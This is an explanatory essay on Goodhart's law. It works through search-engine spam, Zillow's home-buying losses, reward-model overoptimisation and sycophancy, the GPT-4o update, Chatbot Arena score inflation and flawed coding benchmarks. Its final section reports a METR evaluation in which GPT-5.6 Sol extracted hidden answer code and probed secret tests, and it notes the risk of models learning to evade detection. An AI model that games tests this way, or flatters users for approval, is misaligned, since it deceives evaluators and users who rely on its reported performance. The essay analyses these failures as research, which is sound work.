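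Owners of useful pages with 50 to 69 genuine links now have to buy more, although a cut-off of 50 would have accepted their pages as they were. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this extra effort by qualified people the "cost of strategy".

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method can find a nearly optimal public rule when the cost of changing features is the difference in price between the old ones and the new ones, as with books. The rule sets a cut-off for how expensive a set of features is to produce, so a feature that anyone can change for free contributes nothing. That fits the failure of the hidden page descriptions, which took almost no effort to write.

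The jury needs to know these costs at least roughly, and in the links example everyone pays the same price. If a spammer could make links for $1 each while honest owners still paid $10, he could reach a cut-off of 70 with no genuine links. Keeping him out would require a cut-off of 206, which would exclude honest pages with fewer than 186 genuine links. Hardt and colleagues prove that when costs are less orderly, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. Their method beat a standard classifier on real data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming and when the assumed costs contained errors. However, the researchers had to model how spammers would respond.

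The model also counts every change as gaming, although some changes make a page better. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) says that good optimizers make sites faster and easier to use. Publishing a signal can help readers if the easiest way to raise it is to improve the page. Google keeps its specific signals secret to make gaming harder. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because information leaks out, and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Website owners can see those results every day, so secrecy probably slows gaming more than it prevents it.

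### Google's updates of 2011 and 2012

By 2011 Google had a problem with content farms, companies that publish articles in bulk to match popular searches. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gives eHow as an example. On 24 February Google announced a change, later called Panda, that lowered the rankings of sites that copied content or offered little of use. The change noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries in the United States, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). Google did not name its targets. Romenesko's *Google tweaks algorithm to reduce visibility of low-quality sites* reports that Demand Media said in response that some of its content had gone up and some had gone down.

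The 11.8 percent figure measures how many searches changed, not whether the results improved. Google had some evidence of improvement from a browser extension, released a week earlier, that let people block sites from their results. Panda did not use the blocking data, yet it addressed 84 percent of the several dozen most-blocked sites. That made the data a reasonable independent check on whether the change caught bad sites. But the data could not show how many good sites Panda had demoted by mistake, and people who install such an extension may not be typical searchers.

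In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to use data on which sites users had blocked as a signal in some cases. The additional signals affected about 2 percent of US queries. Using the blocking data may have improved the results, but the data were then no longer an independent check on them. It also gave people a possible reason to block competitors' sites. In August, Google launched Panda in other languages, where it typically affected 6 to 9 percent of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

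Google's April 2012 change targeted link schemes and keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with search terms. One of Google's examples was a page of garbled text with links unrelated to the words around them. Google expected ordinary users to notice a difference in 3.1 percent of English queries, and in a larger share for languages with more spam, such as 5 percent for Polish. The post includes no measure of whether searchers were more satisfied afterwards.

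### A year of product searches

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), a study by outside researchers, tracked results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". The researchers collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They did this first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October until September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that applies simple text matching to a fixed collection of popular pages.

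Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks or buys. A site can therefore make money from a high search ranking without testing any products. Affiliate links appeared on 29 percent of the pages from Startpage, 42 percent from Bing, 41 percent from DuckDuckGo and 18 percent from ChatNoir. Startpage's share was 1.6 times ChatNoir's, partly because Startpage also returned 1.4 times as large a share of reviews, which the searches were meant to find.

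Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, as well as longer, simpler and more repetitive text. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, but this compares averages over thousands of pages at each rank, and Bevendorff and colleagues say it can't be used to predict where an individual page will appear.

The link between optimization and poor quality is also less certain than these figures suggest, because simple and repetitive text is only a proxy for poor quality. A reader choosing headphones may prefer simple text. The higher-ranked pages were also longer, and longer texts repeat more words whatever their quality. Bevendorff and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a user study of medical websites, in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimized pages.

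The two lead researchers also sorted the most frequent sites into categories by hand. The table gives the share of those sites in four of the categories. Most of the other sites were shops or social media.

| Kind of site | Startpage (Google) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine review site | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Magazine or newspaper | 31% | 23% | 27% | 7% |
| Low-effort "review farm" | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
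| Spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Google's rivals also had the problem, and had more outright spam. DuckDuckGo's results were so similar to Bing's that the two are not really separate cases. The researchers agreed on 76 percent of the sites and settled disputes in the site's favour, so they may have undercounted the spam.

Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study, including three "helpful content" updates and three aimed at product reviews. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of an update. But pages with affiliate links slowly recovered in the rankings until the next one, which is why Bevendorff and colleagues describe a constant struggle. Some spam sites had started as seemingly legitimate review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists, and others were once-genuine sites that someone had probably bought or hijacked.

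The August and September 2022 updates together had the largest effect, but the researchers collected data only once before them and not again until late October, so anything else that changed in those two months could have contributed. The later updates are easier to judge because the collections were closer together. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages from Startpage fell again after updates in February and April 2023.

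Despite the title, the study found that Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam by the end of the year. Bing started with more spam and improved more. Between February and August 2023, its 95th percentile of affiliate links per page (the number that only one page in 20 exceeds) fell by almost 70 percent. Bing published little about its updates, so the drop could have come from Bing's own changes or from Google putting spam sites out of business. Vocabulary became less varied in the results of all the engines, though variety has the same weakness as a measure of quality.

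### Cheap text and AI answers

The study ended before Google introduced its 2024 rules on mass-produced pages, and before language models had made such pages as cheap to produce as they are in 2026. Bevendorff and colleagues expected generative AI to make it harder to tell ordinary content from spam. The strategic model may explain why. If the price of a bought link fell from $10 to $1 for everyone, the cut-off in the earlier example would have to rise from 70 to about 255, and far more owners of useful pages would have to buy links. Language models have similarly lowered the cost of producing long, fluent, well-organised text. A search engine therefore has to give such text less weight and rely more on signals that are still hard to fake, such as evidence that a reviewer has handled the product.

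When AI systems answer questions from web pages, sellers can write pages to be chosen as sources instead of to rank high in a list of results. This could do more harm than it does in ordinary search. A person who opens a thin review can see that it is thin, but may not be able to tell once a model has rewritten its claims in a confident paragraph.

### The search company's own aims

Spammers would try to manipulate any search engine, however it was funded, but a company that funds its engine through advertising also has its own reasons to show worse results. Brin and Page made this argument in 1998, before Google became an advertising business, and expected such engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" included a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a company that sold advertisements to phone companies would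 struggle to justify that result to them. They also noticed that a major engine did not return a large airline's home page when users searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that search, which it would not have needed if the engine had been better.

The airline case is suggestive, but Brin and Page had no evidence that the engine had left the page out on purpose, and they were promoting a rival engine. Their general point is stronger because it doesn't depend on deliberate bias. If better results reduce the need for advertisements, a company that judges changes to its engine by revenue may reject changes that would help searchers.

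A search engine can also go wrong even without spammers or advertisers. Bevendorff and colleagues note that researchers in practice measure usefulness by clicks and by asking outside assessors whether a page is on topic. An on-topic page can still contain nothing a buyer needs.

The study of product searches can't separate these causes. Bing and DuckDuckGo also sell advertising, so comparing them with Google doesn't isolate the effect of advertising. ChatNoir, a research engine, has no advertisers and returned the least spam, but spammers also have little reason to optimize pages for it.

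## Estimated prices in place of profitable purchases at Zillow

Homeowners could profit from errors in Zillow's price estimates just by refusing low offers and accepting high ones. They didn't have to change anything, unlike website owners, who have to change their pages to exploit Google's signals.

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. In 2018 it began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. When an owner requested an offer online, software estimated the home's resale price, and Zillow based a cash offer on the estimate. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the home, repaired it and put it up for sale. The industry calls such companies iBuyers, short for "instant buyers", and Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin offered similar services. A listed home takes about 90 days on average to sell, so an owner who accepts an instant offer can move much sooner.

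Zillow (2021) told investors on its third-quarter earnings call that the plan depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. The company wanted a small, steady margin instead of a bet on the housing market, and aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites a report that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each, so 2 percent would be about $8,000 per home.

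The goal G was profit on the homes Zillow bought. The proxy M was the accuracy of its price estimates across all homes, including those it never bought.

### Which owners accept

Suppose the estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard error σ of $10,000. Zillow offers exactly its estimate, which is the home's true value plus an error *e*. Owners know the true value and care only about money, so they sell when *e* is above zero. The average overpayment on the homes Zillow buys is then

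E[e | e > 0] = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ ≈ $8,000

Half of the owners sell. The average error is zero across all homes, but on purchased homes it is large enough to eliminate a 2 percent margin on a $400,000 home.

This is adverse selection, in which a better-informed party accepts only the offers that are bad for the party making them. It is also one way Goodhart's law operates. An owner knows about a bad smell or noisy neighbours that are probably missing from the software's data.

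The winner's curse produces a similar loss even when owners have no special knowledge of their homes' value. If two equally accurate companies each offer their estimate and the owner takes the higher one, the winning company overpays by σ/√π, or about $5,600, on average, because the company with the larger overestimate tends to win. If the other company's estimates were perfect, Zillow would win only the homes it had overvalued, and its average overpayment would return to $8,000. The accuracy Zillow needed therefore depended partly on how accurate its competitors were.

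Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said on the call that the company had used historical data and countless simulations to test whether it could forecast prices. But ordinary past sales can't reveal this problem, because the owners in those sales were not deciding whether to accept an offer from Zillow.

Lower offers reduce the loss per home but can't produce a profit if owners care only about price. An iBuyer can make money only because some owners will pay for speed. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that iBuyers paid about $9,000 less than other buyers paid for similar homes. Let *d* be the discount from the estimate and *c* the value of a quick sale to the owner. The owner sells when *e* is greater than *d* − *c*, and the company's average profit per home, before repairs and other costs, is

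d − E[e | e > d − c]

The table uses a $9,000 discount throughout. The other inputs are invented.

| Standard error of estimates | Value of a quick sale to the owner | Share of owners who sell | Average profit per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | 18% | −$5,500 |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | 50% | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $9,000 | 50% | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | $9,000 | 50% | −$7,000 |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | 24% | −$3,900 |

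In the last row, the software is as accurate as in the second, but owners have less reason to want a quick sale, perhaps because listed homes are selling fast. Most owners with fairly valued homes now refuse the offer, and the company loses money on the homes it still buys.

### The closure in 2021

On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce, or 2,000 people according to Fortune (2022). It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow's balance sheet shows that its inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021.

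Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

Barton's stated reason was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow had made 5.76 percent per home in the second quarter and expected to lose 5 to 7 percent in the fourth. He added that a larger business would need too much capital and that labour and supply problems had delayed the processing of homes. He also said Zillow had bought from only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer.

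In February, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling off homes faster, and with better results per home, than it had expected. According to The Real Deal (2022), it still lost about $25,000 before interest on each home it sold, and $880 million on the whole business.

### Forecasts, volume and repairs

Adverse selection alone would probably cause fairly steady losses, so it does not easily explain why Zillow went from a good profit to a heavy loss within two quarters. A swing of 11 to 13 percentage points across thousands of homes suggests that the forecasts were wrong in the same direction for most homes at once, which supports Barton's account. Buchak and colleagues note that house prices were still rising in most markets in 2021, but Zillow would still have overpaid if it had expected them to rise faster than they did.

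Such a forecasting error costs Zillow more because owners choose whether to accept its offers. Suppose that, in addition to the individual errors in the first example, every estimate is $10,000 too high for half the year and $10,000 too low for the other half. If Zillow applies no discount and owners care only about price, 84 percent of owners sell in the first half and Zillow overpays by $12,900 on average. In the second half, 16 percent sell and it overpays by $5,300 on average. Because Zillow buys about five times as many homes when its forecasts are too high, it overpays by an average of $11,700 over the year, although its average error across all homes is still zero. Owners can take advantage of this without predicting the market, by comparing the offer with what their home would fetch today.

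Another explanation, for which these sources offer only circumstantial evidence, is that Zillow deliberately raised its offers to buy more homes. Barton said the business would be consistently profitable only at scale, which gave Zillow a motive. Buchak and colleagues write that Zillow expanded more aggressively than other iBuyers, though they decline to speculate about why. If managers did raise offers to reach a volume target, the number of purchases had become a second proxy, and Zillow could have overpaid even for homes that its software had valued correctly. But in their prepared remarks on the call, neither Barton nor the finance chief, Allen Parker, said that this had happened. Parker said only that the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations.

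In October Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes and blamed a backlog in renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Third-quarter revenue from the homes business was $1.2 billion, about $250 million less than the company had forecast, mainly because it could not renovate and resell homes quickly enough. The delays also left Zillow exposed to price changes for longer, but the homes business paid only $15.7 million in interest that quarter, about a twentieth of the write-down. The shortage of repair capacity probably made the losses worse, but it doesn't explain why Zillow had agreed to such high prices.

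Zillow could separate these causes by comparing its estimate, its offer and the eventual sale price for every home it made an offer on, including those whose owners refused and sold to someone else. If the estimates were too high by the same amount for the homes it bought and the homes it didn't, the market forecast was at fault. If they were further above the sale price for the homes it bought, selection also contributed. Offers above the estimates would suggest that Zillow was deliberately trying to buy more homes. Outsiders can look up many of the sale prices, but they would also need Zillow's estimates and offers.

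### How far research supports adverse selection

Buchak and colleagues studied home sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta, including more than 6,000 purchases and sales by iBuyers. Recorded features such as size and age, together with local price trends, explained over 80 percent of the variation in iBuyers' transaction prices, compared with 68 percent for other transactions. Other buyers therefore seem to use information that a simple pricing formula misses, such as the view or the state of the house next door.

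The researchers then used sales from before iBuyers existed to predict which homes such a formula would misprice. iBuyers bought no homes in the hardest-to-price quarter, and they generally avoided homes with large expected errors, even after the researchers allowed for how quickly homes tend to sell. Companies might avoid such homes because they fear adverse selection or simply because the results would vary more. The returns are better evidence of adverse selection, because iBuyers earned the least on the hard-to-price homes they did buy, and random errors unrelated to owners' decisions would not lower the average return.

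But the homes iBuyers bought do not look unusually bad overall. iBuyers bought at 3.6 percent below the price of similar homes and resold at 1.6 percent above it, usually without major renovations, whereas homes with serious hidden faults should have resold for less. In those years, iBuyers seem to have limited adverse selection by choosing homes that were easy to value. Gregor Matvos, one of the researchers, told Vanek Smith and Ma that iBuyers concentrated on standardised houses in a narrow price range.

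The researchers built a model of the housing market to study other conditions. In the model, iBuyers lose most of their speed advantage when the market is extremely fast, with a typical listing selling in about 30 days. Their market share falls almost to zero, and about 80 percent of the homes they buy and judge to be in good condition are actually low-quality. This result resembles the last row of the earlier table. Zillow was buying in a similar market. In June 2021, the median home found a buyer in under 30 days in 67 percent of American metropolitan areas, up from 5 percent a year earlier.

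The 80 percent figure comes from a simulation, and the model assumes that owners know about repairs the company can't see. *iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, also assumes that quick offers rely on what sellers report, so its model is not independent evidence that selection caused Zillow's losses. Buchak and colleagues added their explanation of Zillow's exit after the event, using a model fitted to data that end in 2018. But their paper had already described their central point, the conflict between speed and accuracy, in December 2020, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

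Zillow's low acceptance rate is similarly hard to interpret. If price alone had determined who accepted, the 10 percent who sold would have been the owners whose homes Zillow had overvalued most. If Zillow's estimates had a standard error of $10,000, those homes would have been overvalued by about $17,500 on average, before any discount. But people also refuse offers because they dislike the fees or decide not to move, so the effect of selection could be much smaller.

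There is good evidence that adverse selection limits which homes iBuyers can profitably buy. Its contribution to Zillow's 2021 losses is inferred, and an error in the market forecast better explains the sudden swing.

### Opendoor and the other survivors

Adverse selection alone can't explain why Zillow closed its home-buying business in 2021, because Opendoor also dealt with well-informed owners and kept operating. Buchak and colleagues write that other iBuyers appear to have bought fewer homes in late 2021, as the paper's model suggests they should have. Opendoor may also have priced homes more accurately than Zillow did. If so, owners with offers from both companies would have sold to Zillow mainly when it had overvalued their homes, an example of the winner's curse. Testing this hypothesis would require both companies' estimates and offers.

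Companies that stayed in the business after Zillow left have not clearly made it profitable. Redfin closed its home-buying programme in 2022. In an article for Columbia Business School written after June 2025, Tomasz Piskorski, another of the researchers, says that Opendoor's net margins have been persistently negative, generally between −5 and −15 percent of revenue. He says such companies may need more time, as Amazon did, but warns that a valuation error of just above 5 percent of a home's value can attract enough owners of overvalued homes to make an iBuyer's market share collapse.

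## User approval and test scores in place of helpfulness in language models

A company that builds a chatbot has no record of how helpful each answer was, whereas Zillow could check its price estimates against what homes later sold for. The company therefore asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It then uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. The goal G is helpfulness, the label is the rater's choice, and the proxy M is the reward model's score. Because the reward model is learned from data, its scores can be wrong for answers unlike those in its training data, even if the raters never make a mistake.

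### From ratings to rewards

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual method. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for an answer y to a given prompt. The widely used Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater's choice between answers y and y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

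If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being the one a rater prefers. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually limit how far this can go by maximizing

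average reward − (1/η) × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number η sets the optimization pressure. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(ηr), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Shapira and colleagues use this to explain sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees in 20 percent of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. The table compares two invented reward models. The first scores every agreeing answer 1 point above a correction. The second scores 90 percent of agreeing answers 1 point below a correction and the other 10 percent 4 points above it.

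| Optimization pressure (η) | Share of answers that agree, first reward model | Share of answers that agree, second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 19% |
| 1 | 40% | 59% |
| 2 | 65% | 99% |

On average, the second reward model scores corrections higher than sycophantic replies, and weak optimization against it makes the chatbot slightly less sycophantic. Strong optimization makes the chatbot more sycophantic, because a few extreme scores come to outweigh the average. A developer who tested this reward model only with weak optimization would think it was safe.

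The starting model matters too. If it agreed with the false belief 1 percent of the time, the first reward model would raise that to just 2.7 percent at η = 1. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimization amplifies a bias in the rewards but does not create it. When the rewards come from people's ratings, the bias comes from raters who like answers that agree with them. The researchers found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level.

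### How much optimization a reward model can bear

The older paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known laboratory measurement of how the true score changes as a language model is pushed towards a higher proxy score. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these judgements to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

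One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain in the gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, and beyond that the optimized model is worse than the original model. With invented values of 1.2 for α and 0.3 for β, the peak comes at d = 2.

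| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance from the starting model (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.14 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.79 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout such a table, so it doesn't show when to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the method that companies use to train chatbots, the best fit was d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

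Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculate, but did not test, that retraining the reward model on fresh ratings k times during optimization would add βd log k to the final score in reinforcement learning if α and β stayed the same each time.

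The gold model is the study's main weakness. It was another reward model, built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so the two may share errors. An answer that both overrated would have counted as good. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they really want, which is the gap that produces sycophancy. The study is good evidence that a learned proxy fails under enough optimization, but a company can't use its numbers to predict when its own chatbot will reach the peak. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, much as essay-scoring software rewarded padding.

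### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

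OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

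Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that look beneficial alone can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the candid answer 0.2 ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 0.1 ahead.

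OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. It is therefore uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody doing hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its release process. The company relied on the test results over the testers' impressions and later called this "the wrong call".

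The A/B test was a less independent check than it seemed, because it measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. If flattery earns approval, it will do well in both training and the test. A check on cost could not find the fault in the hospital software for much the same reason. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

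Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, a change YouTube was also trying to make.

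There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. In its system card for GPT-5, a later model, the company claimed significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, about an update launched that October, introduced tests for emotional reliance, which had not been part of the release process in April. However, these are the company's own measurements, and the addendum relies on language models as graders, so a learned proxy is now also used to check the results.

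### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Developers also want their models to rank high on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, so an Arena score measures approval much as a reward model does.

In April 2025 Meta entered on LMArena's site a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized for human preference. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customization clearer. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then arranged to test the standard version as well.

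Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Many of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models. The researchers argue that if a company can test many variants and publish only the best score, its model will look better than it is. To demonstrate this, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

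LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these scores are within the normal range of statistical error. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that keeps its best score benefits from that error. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what the published ranges imply, the highest score among 20 identical models will be about 19 points too high on average.

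The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants (a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10). LMArena replies that this result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores are spread. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release.

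Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a variant's score, but not the effect of a lasting preference among voters for its style. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. LMArena regards gains from real differences as healthy because the developer has found its best model. That is true only if votes are a good guide to helpfulness, and the Llama 4 entry is a reason to doubt that they are. In a separate post, Willison complains that LMArena's first public reply skipped over the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

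Access to the Arena's data may also help. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the Arena.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

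The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6 percent with the Arena's, but a correlation among existing models may not hold once a model is trained for the test. The small drop on MMLU is also weak evidence of harm, since users may care more about the kinds of questions people ask on the Arena.

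LMArena promised to state openly that every developer may test several variants. It also promised that, after heavy private testing, it would label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It denies that its policy was ever secret. Under its September 2025 policy, the leaderboard lists only models that are generally available.

### Flawed coding tests

Coding benchmarks can have flawed tests, even though pass-or-fail scoring seems less exposed to questions of taste. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each one, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent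 of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked whether the model had fixed faults it had not been asked to fix.

A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room for better programming to raise scores. A model could still score higher if it knew what the hidden tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to release notes that named the unstated requirement. The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but not how many points they gained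 from it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review.

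At a pass rate of 80.3 percent, a model passes 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, at least 56 to 105 of its passes must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, and the engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Models may also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

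Most of these flaws were there from the start, but they mattered less when scores were low. A model that passes 23 percent of tasks fails many sound ones, so its score can rise a lot as it gets better at programming. Among high-scoring models, the difference between two scores may depend mostly on the broken tasks.

### When the model cheats

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into a different difficulty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

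METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. An agent that looks for shortcuts like these could do serious damage if it had access to systems outside the test.

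The result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A smaller example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. If the evaluator drops the four tasks, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent. None of these figures measures what the evaluator cares about, which is how many of the four the model could have solved honestly. Dropping the four tasks would be fair only if they were typical of the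 rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the general trend. It also notes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

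The amount of cheating that evaluators detect is a proxy for how much a model cheats. METR was somewhat reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if a future model appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

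## Four mechanisms of Goodhart's law and the cases that show them

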